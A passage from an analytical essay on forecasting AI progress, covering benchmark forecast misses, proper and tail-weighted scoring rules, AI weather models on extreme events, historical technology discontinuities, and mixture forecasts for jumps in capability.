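The AI Digest recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They were an unusual group, so their good record on benchmarks doesn't show that policymakers or typical experts would have done as well. Enthusiasm about AI doesn't explain the record, since respondents who expected such AI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

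### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

When Cotra made the January forecast, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon on record, at about 5 hours. The forecast had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after that model, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally and gave more weight to the results on the hardest tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, four of them reliably. With ten months left, Cotra found it implausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and in March raised the best guess for December's horizon to over 100 hours.

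In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours. By that figure, the January median was only 3 hours too low, and the March guess was nearly four times too high. If the upper half of the January distribution was lognormal, 27 hours fell at about the 58th percentile.

The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks twice after January. Two weeks after the forecast, METR (2026) moved to a larger task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, mostly with similar results. The choice of statistical method mattered more as models approached the limit of that set. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones, which lowered some horizons by up to 20%.

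The November figure comes from a new set of much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for these tasks are estimates. Going from 5 hours on the old tasks to 27 on the new ones in about a year implies a doubling time of five months, but METR's November estimate is 3.6 months. The two sets may therefore not share a scale, and nobody knows how the best current models would score on the tasks Cotra had in mind.

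METR's estimates would need a large correction for the March guess to be right. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%. The same increase would bring the November figure to 35 to 40 hours, still no higher than Cotra's 80th percentile in January. A new model could set another record before the year ends, but reaching 100 hours would take almost two more doublings.

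Shrinkage would have helped in March. On the long-run trend, the record should have been about 6.4 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. A forecaster who treated half of the model's lead over the trend, measured in doublings, as noise would have put its true horizon at about 9 hours. Ten more months at the long-run pace would then give 24 hours, the same as the January median. A doubling every four months would give 50 hours. The choice of pace matters more than the amount of shrinkage, and in March a forecaster had good reasons for either pace.

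### The AI Futures Project's miss

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely quickly. In August 2026 the group updated a model that predicts how much AI will speed up AI progress. Several members entered their own assumptions, so the model gave each a different distribution.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

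This miss matters because the model explicitly included AI that accelerates its own development, rather than assuming steady progress. Its users also expected more from AI than nearly anyone else, but they still predicted that the effect would arrive later than it did.

But the 1.7 is an estimate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and raising the overall speed-up of 2 to the power 0.8 gives about 1.7. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which by the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up between 1.2 and 2.4. If the true figure was near 1.2, the August forecast might not have been far wrong.

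The group also changed its other forecasts sharply. In August its most optimistic member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November all of the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. The new forecasts may be right, but Cotra's revision in March and the reaction to o3 show that forecasters can also overshoot after a surprise.

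### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters expected jumps that did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly strong arguments that time horizons could reach 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success). GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

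*AI 2027* had the SWE-bench score reaching 85% by the end of August 2025, while the actual record was 75%, as a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out. But if the inferred speed-up of 1.7 is right, the scenario was five months too slow on AI-driven acceleration in 2026.

Some forecasters expected progress to slow down instead. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year. It could still happen in 2027, as the forecast allows.

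The broadest challenge is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the writer Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their models perform on tasks inside the companies. He converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons.

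At an 80% success rate, Faisal gives internal horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly 9 hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly 6 hours). The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times the internal figures. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast implied.

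Much of the difference in level is unsurprising. METR has long warned that its tasks are tidier than real work. It also times people who are new to a project. They take longer than the employees who normally do such work, which makes the horizons longer.

The 80% standard also magnifies the gap. According to tdo, GPT-5's horizon falls from 137 minutes at 50% success to 25 minutes at 80%. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible for any model, for example because the instructions leave out something essential. A model would then have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, that would reduce the horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. Naam acknowledges this objection and answers it in an addendum. Impossible tasks alone could hardly explain a factor of 33.

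The slow growth is stronger evidence for Naam's argument. If real work always lagged benchmarks by the same factor, a forecaster could correct for the lag once and keep using the trend. A widening gap means that the benchmark trend overstates the pace of useful progress as well as its level. But four months of data from one company is limited evidence that the gap is widening.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on these tasks.

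METR's new tests of judgement had similar results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that one recent model was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

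Naam's evidence therefore counts against forecasts of how soon AI will transform research or office work, but it doesn't show that forecasts of benchmark scores were too high. It is also limited as evidence about hacking, where an attacker who can try many times doesn't need an 80% success rate.

### Is the bias systematic?

The same improvements in language models raised the scores behind all four of the tournament's AI results, so the results aren't separate evidence of bias. If we treated them as separate, the evidence would look overwhelming. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500.

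If one burst of progress was enough to produce all four, the chance of seeing them together could be as high as the chance of the least likely one. That chance was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' record still suggests that their forecasts were too low, but the experts' record could be bad luck.

The 2026 misses overlap in the same way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also writes that AI was better at AI research than he had realised. He and the AI Futures Project were both surprised by the same report on the same company, so their surprises are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

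Another problem is that milestones that arrive earlier than predicted enter the record before those that arrive later. If someone predicts a milestone for 2032 and it arrives in 2025, the error is clear in 2025, but if it arrives in 2040, the error isn't clear until 2032 has passed. The virology survey asked about thirteen capabilities, most of which respondents expected between 2030 and 2040. The researchers have shown that AI has reached one of them and probably a second. The others may also arrive early, but any that will arrive late can't be counted yet.

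Public attention adds to the imbalance because forecasters are more likely to write about a startling miss than a dull success. Even well-calibrated forecasters look biased if we judge them only on surprises. In March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast was much too conservative, but November's less dramatic figure suggests that the forecast was about right.

Benchmark records also never fall, so a forecast of almost no change can be far too low, even when progress is steady, but only slightly too high.

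The AI Digest survey avoids most of these problems, but its evidence for bias is weak. Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. Even if the benchmarks were independent, at least four of five results would land above unbiased forecasters' medians about 19% of the time.

The evidence best supports a narrower criticism, that superforecasters in 2022 and biology experts a few years later underestimated how soon AI would do well on difficult written tests. Their errors seem to come more from reluctance to expect change, or from not knowing what AI could already do, than from sticking to the trend. People who followed AI closely predicted benchmark results much better, with hacking as the main exception. That exception matters because hacking is one of the dangerous capabilities, but so far the evidence for it is one median forecast that was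 too low on one test.

A firmer answer needs more outcomes. If the true share of results above forecasters' medians were three-quarters, it would take about 30 independent outcomes to have a good chance of distinguishing it from the expected half. The AI Digest has run its survey again for 2026, but results within a year tend to be correlated, so each new survey may add only one or two independent outcomes.

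## Scoring forecasts on average and in the tail

A track record long enough to show whether forecasters' medians are too low may still reveal little about the accuracy of the small probabilities they give to unusually large gains, because such gains are rare. How soon an error in those probabilities shows up depends partly on the scoring method.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules aren't proper, such as one that penalizes the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability of 5%, an honest forecast of 5% has an expected penalty of 0.095, while a forecast of 0% has an expected penalty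 of 0.05. Under this rule, forecasters would learn to report 0% for every unlikely event.

The two most popular proper rules for yes-or-no events, according to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For a forecast probability p and an outcome y of 1 or 0, they are

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

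Lower is better for both scores. If the forecast probability is p and the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². No forecaster can avoid the first term, and the second is the amount that a wrong probability adds to the score. The table shows the expected scores when q is 5%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
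| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 0.1% | 0.0499 | 0.346 |
| 0% | 0.0500 | Infinite |

If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% will on average score only about 3% worse than the correct forecaster on the Brier score, but 21% worse on the log score. This is because the Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is small when both are small, while the log score depends on their ratio. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the log score may therefore suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

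It takes many questions to tell which forecaster is better from either score. Over 20 independent questions like this one, there is a 36% chance that no event happens. In that case, the 1% forecaster has a total Brier score of 0.002, against 0.05 for the forecaster who had the probability right, and has the better log score. A single event would reverse both rankings. Even over 100 questions, the 1% forecaster has the better log score 12% of the time.

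### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to examine forecasts only after something extreme has happened. In our example, that means looking only at the questions on which the event occurred. On those, the 1% forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.98, the 5% forecaster gets 0.90, and someone who always says 90% gets 0.01 and looks best. But over all the questions, that person's expected score is 0.77, about sixteen times as bad as the correct forecaster's.

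*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if we grade only the extreme outcomes, under any proper score, forecasters get the best expected score by acting as if an extreme outcome were certain. They must then either exaggerate or look incompetent. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which they had not warned the public about. They were acquitted only in 2015.

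Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated outcomes that followed a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A signal that forecasters could know in advance accounted for a third of the variance, and the rest was noise. They scored three forecasters with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a whole predictive distribution. It takes the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be at or below a cutoff, and adds up these scores over all possible cutoffs.

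| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes | Tail-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the signal correctly | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Uses the signal, then adds 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The third forecaster is far too high nearly every time, but has the best score on the largest outcomes. The first forecaster makes the best possible use of the signal and still falls short on those outcomes. When the outcome is 3, the first forecaster's central estimate averages 1, and the shortfall grows as outcomes get more extreme. So a forecast that fell well below a record-breaking AI model's result is not by itself evidence of bias.

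The same reversal appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall scores looked worse than a simpler one when they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

We can avoid the dilemma by grouping forecasts by the probability assigned instead of by what happened. For example, we could collect every event that forecasters gave a 5% chance and count how many occurred. We can't do this with the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, because they include only events that happened.

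### Tail-weighted scores and tail calibration

A tail-weighted score concentrates on extreme outcomes without discarding the other cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS, shown in the table's last column, adds up the Brier scores only for cutoffs above a level r:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, with z running from r to infinity

F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The score stays proper because the forecaster or evaluator sets r in advance and every case counts, including those in which nothing extreme happened, so false alarms worsen the score.

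On the invented index, suppose two forecasters both expect 112 in month 12. One uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and the other uses 4. We set r at 118. If the result is below 118, the narrow forecast gets almost no penalty and the wide one gets 0.004. If the result is 121, the narrow forecast's penalty is 3.00 and the wide one's is 2.80. If these are the only two outcomes, the wide forecast has the lower average penalty if the result is 121 more than about 2% of the time.

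In the simulation, the threshold-weighted score restores the correct ranking of the three forecasters. But the top two have nearly equal scores, 0.018 and 0.019, so it may take a lot of data to tell a well-informed forecaster from one who knows only how outcomes usually vary.

Tail calibration is a different kind of check. It asks whether extreme outcomes occur as often as forecast, and whether they are as large as forecast when they occur. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, test the first part with the occurrence ratio:

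occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 2% chance, the forecaster expects 4 of them to happen. If 10 happen, the ratio of actual to expected events is 2.5, so the forecaster underestimated how likely they were. For the second part, we look only at the outcomes above t and check how far above it they landed. About half should exceed the median of the part of the forecast that lies above t.

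A forecaster can pass the ordinary calibration test and still fail this one. In an example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster puts half the probability on that range and the other half either just below it or just above it, at random. These errors cancel, so outcomes exceed each forecast percentile exactly as often as they should. But the forecast probability of an outcome above 0.9 averages 30%, while the true probability is 10%.

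Good scores don't guarantee an accurate tail either. Extremes contribute so little to the average that a forecast with a badly wrong tail can have an expected score almost as good as the best possible one. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and show that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

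### When average and tail accuracy conflict

A forecaster with the correct predictive distribution doesn't have to trade average accuracy against accuracy in the tail. That distribution has the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, including rules that emphasise the tail, and it is calibrated in the tail. The two kinds of accuracy conflict when the forecaster can't provide the correct distribution.

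One reason may be that the forecast has to be a single number. Suppose the index has an 80% chance of reaching 112 and a 20% chance of reaching 124. A forecast of 114.4 minimizes the expected squared error, but someone preparing for the worst tenth of cases needs to plan for 124. No single number serves both purposes. Shrinkage created the same conflict in the baseball example, where it reduced the total error but left Clemente's estimate too low.

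A forecaster whose distribution has the wrong shape must also choose between fitting ordinary results and fitting the tail. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the result comes from a bell curve around 112 and a 5% chance that it comes from one around 124, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the forecaster can use only a single bell curve, the one with the best expected log score has a mean of 112.6 and a standard deviation of 3.3. It gives a 0.2% chance of a result above 122, when the true chance is 4.2%. To match that figure with the same mean, the forecaster would have to raise the standard deviation to 5.4, which makes the forecast much too wide for ordinary cases. Developers of forecasting models can choose how to balance the two. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes one method, which adds a penalty for poor tail calibration to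 the score used in training.

When data are scarce, overall and tail-weighted scores can appear to favour different forecasts even when one forecast is better on both. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a bell-curve forecast with an equal mixture of that curve and the true distribution. Given enough data, the mixture is better under any proper score. But as they raised the threshold of the tail-weighted scores, their test favoured the mixture less often, and under two of the three scores it favoured the bell curve more often. When no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the thinner tail automatically scores better.

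### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 2% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. Out of 200 events, we would expect 4 to happen if the first forecaster is right and 10 if the second is. We could choose the second forecaster if at least 8 happen. If the true probability is 2%, we would wrongly choose the second forecaster about 5% of the time. If it is 5%, we would correctly choose the second 79% of the time. Reducing both kinds of error to about 5% takes roughly 400 events.

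A better score wouldn't reduce these numbers. The difference between the two forecasters' total log scores measures how much more probability one of them gave to the actual results. Lerch and colleagues point to a theorem by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, which shows that a test based on this difference distinguishes the forecasters at least as often as any other test with the same rate of false positives.

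AI forecasters have far fewer than 200 independent outcomes. At one or two a year, collecting 200 would take at least a century. Asking more questions about the same models helps only a little. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of just 0.1, 200 of them would give about as precise an estimate of the average rate as 10 independent ones.

Forecasts of less extreme outcomes are easier to check. Suppose a quarter of results land above forecasters' 90th percentiles, instead of the intended tenth. With 40 independent results, we could test for this by checking whether 8 or more land above that level. The test would detect the problem 82% of the time, with a 4% risk of a false positive. But passing it wouldn't show that the 99th percentile was right, unless we also knew the shape of the tail.

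### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters have far more data. Many of their AI models learned from past weather by minimising squared error, which trains a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models that give single-valued forecasts with HRES, a leading physics-based model. The table shows their results for record heat in 2022.

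| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The AI models forecast too few records and HRES forecast too many. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues graded only the occasions when a record was broken, but it came last at longer range when they used a tail-weighted squared error that covered every occasion. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so someone more worried about misses would need a different one. The models had roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they forecast them.

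AI models that forecast a full range of outcomes do much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them against a physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Three days ahead, the occurrence ratio for record heat was 1.48 for the physics ensemble, which underestimated the number of records, and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the AI models. Much of the earlier underprediction therefore seems to come from asking models for a single average, not from an inability to forecast extremes.

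These results depend on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather, which contained about 796,000 and 623,000 local heat records. Only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI models clearly won on the first reconstruction, but the results were mixed on the second. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also used the second one and looked at heat far beyond the old records. The physics ensemble forecast about eight times too many of these cases, though this estimate rests on only 28 that occurred. People who forecast AI capability have a similar problem when the choice of benchmark or token limit determines whether a new model counts as a jump.

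Progress has also been uneven across types of weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI model predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than the physics ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate their strongest winds, and its better average scores near the storms did not reveal this.

### Training without the strongest storms

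In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so they removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version that lost the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting values.

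They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, while somewhat underpredicting their intensity. The forecasts from the version trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken, in effect pulling the forecast back toward the range of its training data.

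All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so this failure did not show up in the usual average scores. It wasn't apparent from the forecasts either, because they looked like plausible forecasts of moderate storms.

The researchers also trained versions on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin, which suggests that the model had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The training data for all versions also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but those didn't help, probably because they form and grow through different physical processes.

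The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. Later results suggest that better training data can improve intensity forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data, and that predicts cyclone intensity better than specialised physics-based models. But good intensity forecasts alone don't show whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, which was the question Sun and colleagues asked.

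### From weather to AI progress

The warning about average scores applies to AI forecasts. A trend fitted to years without a jump contains little evidence about jumps, so forecasters should also look at past jumps in other benchmarks or technologies. The results from the two ocean basins tentatively suggest that similar causes, such as a new training method, make those jumps more useful as evidence than size alone does.

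Other parts of the comparison are weaker. FourCastNet could learn only from its training data, while a person can reason about a jump that has never happened. The laws of physics also stay the same from one storm to the next. AI developers, however, keep changing how they build models, so even a long record of past jumps might be a poor guide to the next one.

AI forecasters can still publish a full distribution instead of a single number, the change that helped in weather forecasting. But they don't have thousands of cases to check the distribution's far tail against.

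## Forecasts that give jumps their own probability

A forecaster who can't check the far tail against past cases can still estimate it by separately stating how likely a jump is and how large it would be. The history of other technologies is a starting point.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress, which it calls discontinuities. The researchers divide the progress since the last record by the earlier yearly pace, then subtract the years that passed. This gives the size of the jump in years instead of months. Korzekwa (2020) uses the George Washington Bridge as an example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest suspension bridge span grew by 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over a century at the old pace.

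AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one as at least 100 years. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out, and labelled the clear cases robust.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and counted 88 discontinuities in 20 of them (AI Impacts 2015, last updated 2021). Fourteen of these, in 12 trends, were both large and robust. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), discontinuities of this size made up on average 1.4% of a trend's new data points but 14% of its total progress.

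These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped, then looked for data on the promising ones. The 32% share of trends with a large, robust discontinuity is therefore at best an upper bound.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* instead starts from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list. Its author judged, mostly from the Wikipedia entries, that 12 of them had a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The guess of a third looks reasonable, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies, nearly all of which the author had counted as plausible big discontinuities, and had found discontinuities in three.

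Neither rate applies directly to AI models, because the cutoffs are so high. Grace reports no substantial discontinuity in either of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. But the best chess program of 2008 was four years ahead of its trend, and AlexNet, which transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was very short. Counted in months, both leads are several times as large as any measured in 2026.

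The survey is more useful for showing where jumps occur. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Trends in how well a product does its main job averaged 0.3, and none of those six trends had a large one. If AI follows this pattern, a general index should rise more smoothly than an ability that developers improve only as a by-product. AISI describes hacking as such an ability.

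The size of a jump also depends on which curve a forecaster extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which rises ever more steeply toward a fixed date.

Jumps often came with a change of pace. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new superconductor was discovered in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. But in six of the 20 trends with discontinuities, none coincided with a sharp change of pace, so a forecaster who sees a jump should assign a higher probability to a change of pace without assuming one.

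### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated whether AI would advance gradually or suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the debate. Christiano expected world output to double within a four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful.

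In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful plane, but these weren't just slightly slower planes. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery humans have, yet they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain in that ability. He argued that AI companies do look for useful abilities and should find the easy gains as they go. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows that a small design change can open up many abilities at once.

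AI Impacts' survey supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. The smooth trends in main performance fit Christiano's argument that people make step-by-step improvements in what they aim at. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, fits Yudkowsky's argument. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count toward the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The record then rose about fourfold. Success on a long cyberattack can appear suddenly in the same way.

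The two men disagreed about probabilities more than about what was possible. Christiano himself gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

### What the 2025 olympiad result settled

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events could soon test, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Both estimates were well above the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament.

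*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a Google model solved five of the olympiad's six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions. An OpenAI model solved the same five problems, although *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) notes that OpenAI had not officially entered. Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one, but neither man had thought gold likely.

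Yudkowsky's forecast gave the result twice the probability that Christiano's did. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won, Christiano's weight would have risen only from 50% to 52%, because both had expected that outcome. A single event that one forecaster thought twice as likely as the other did is weak evidence about whose general view of progress is right.

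Christiano had also explained in advance that a gold medal would be little evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in AI that proves theorems. He expected a win to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he said he would change his mind less if an AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, since neither model solved the sixth problem.

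The final step to gold was also not clearly a jump. Google's systems had already solved four problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. One of Google's 2024 systems had solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that an earlier version of the winning model had solved one rated 30. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50 that could have revealed a large gain.

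Willison (2025) quotes a statement that OpenAI's olympiad result used recently developed techniques and surprised many of the company's researchers, which is some evidence of a jump. A new technique may well have produced one, but the olympiad couldn't measure its size. The low 2021 forecasts were wrong mostly because they underestimated four years of accumulated progress, and a forecaster could have made the same error without any jump in 2025.

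### Building the forecast step by step

A mixture forecast combines several distributions and gives each a probability. The forecast here predicts how many months ahead of trend the next leading model will be.

The first part is the trend, which sets the expected lead at zero. The second is ordinary error, from measurement noise and small differences between models. If this error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 months, a model has a 0.13% probability of landing more than 6 months ahead of trend, because that takes an error of more than three standard deviations.

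The third part is the jump. Suppose one release in ten gains an extra 7 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The average matches Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, but the other numbers are only illustrative. Ordinary error still affects a release with a jump, so its lead has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 months. Such a release lands more than 6 months ahead 61% of the time. The overall chance is

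0.9 × 0.13% + 0.1 × 61% = 6.2%

The mean forecast rises by only 0.7 months (0.1 × 7), and the median by about a week. But the chance of a lead above 6 months becomes 46 times as large.

As with the two bell curves around 112 and 124, a single wider curve can't replace the mixture. A curve with the mixture's mean and standard deviation gives a 0.01% chance of landing more than 12 months ahead, compared with 0.8% for the mixture.

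The table shows how the forecast depends on the jump rate. The last column covers seven releases, about the number of record-setting models per year in Epoch AI's trend. It assumes that jumps are independent and that the forecaster moves the trend line up after each jump.

| Jump rate per release | Rise in mean (months) | More than 6 months ahead | More than 12 months ahead | At least one of seven releases more than 6 months ahead |
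|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.13% | Almost 0% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.35 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 36% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 12% | 1.7% | 60% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 18% | 2.5% | 76% |

Raising the assumed rate of jumps from zero to 5% makes a 6-month lead more than 20 times as likely, while raising it from 5% to 10% only doubles the chance. Two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of two, as Christiano's and Yudkowsky's did, are therefore much closer to each other than to a forecaster who assumes no jumps.

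The mixture also helps a forecaster interpret a surprising result. If 10% of releases involve a jump, there is a 24% chance that a model scoring 4 months above the line reflects one, and an 84% chance for a model scoring 6 months above. The forecaster can therefore treat most of the 4-month lead as noise and most of the 6-month lead as real, similar to using a heavy-tailed prior. If only 2% of releases involve a jump, the chance that a 6-month lead reflects one falls to about 50%.

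### Where the jump rate can come from

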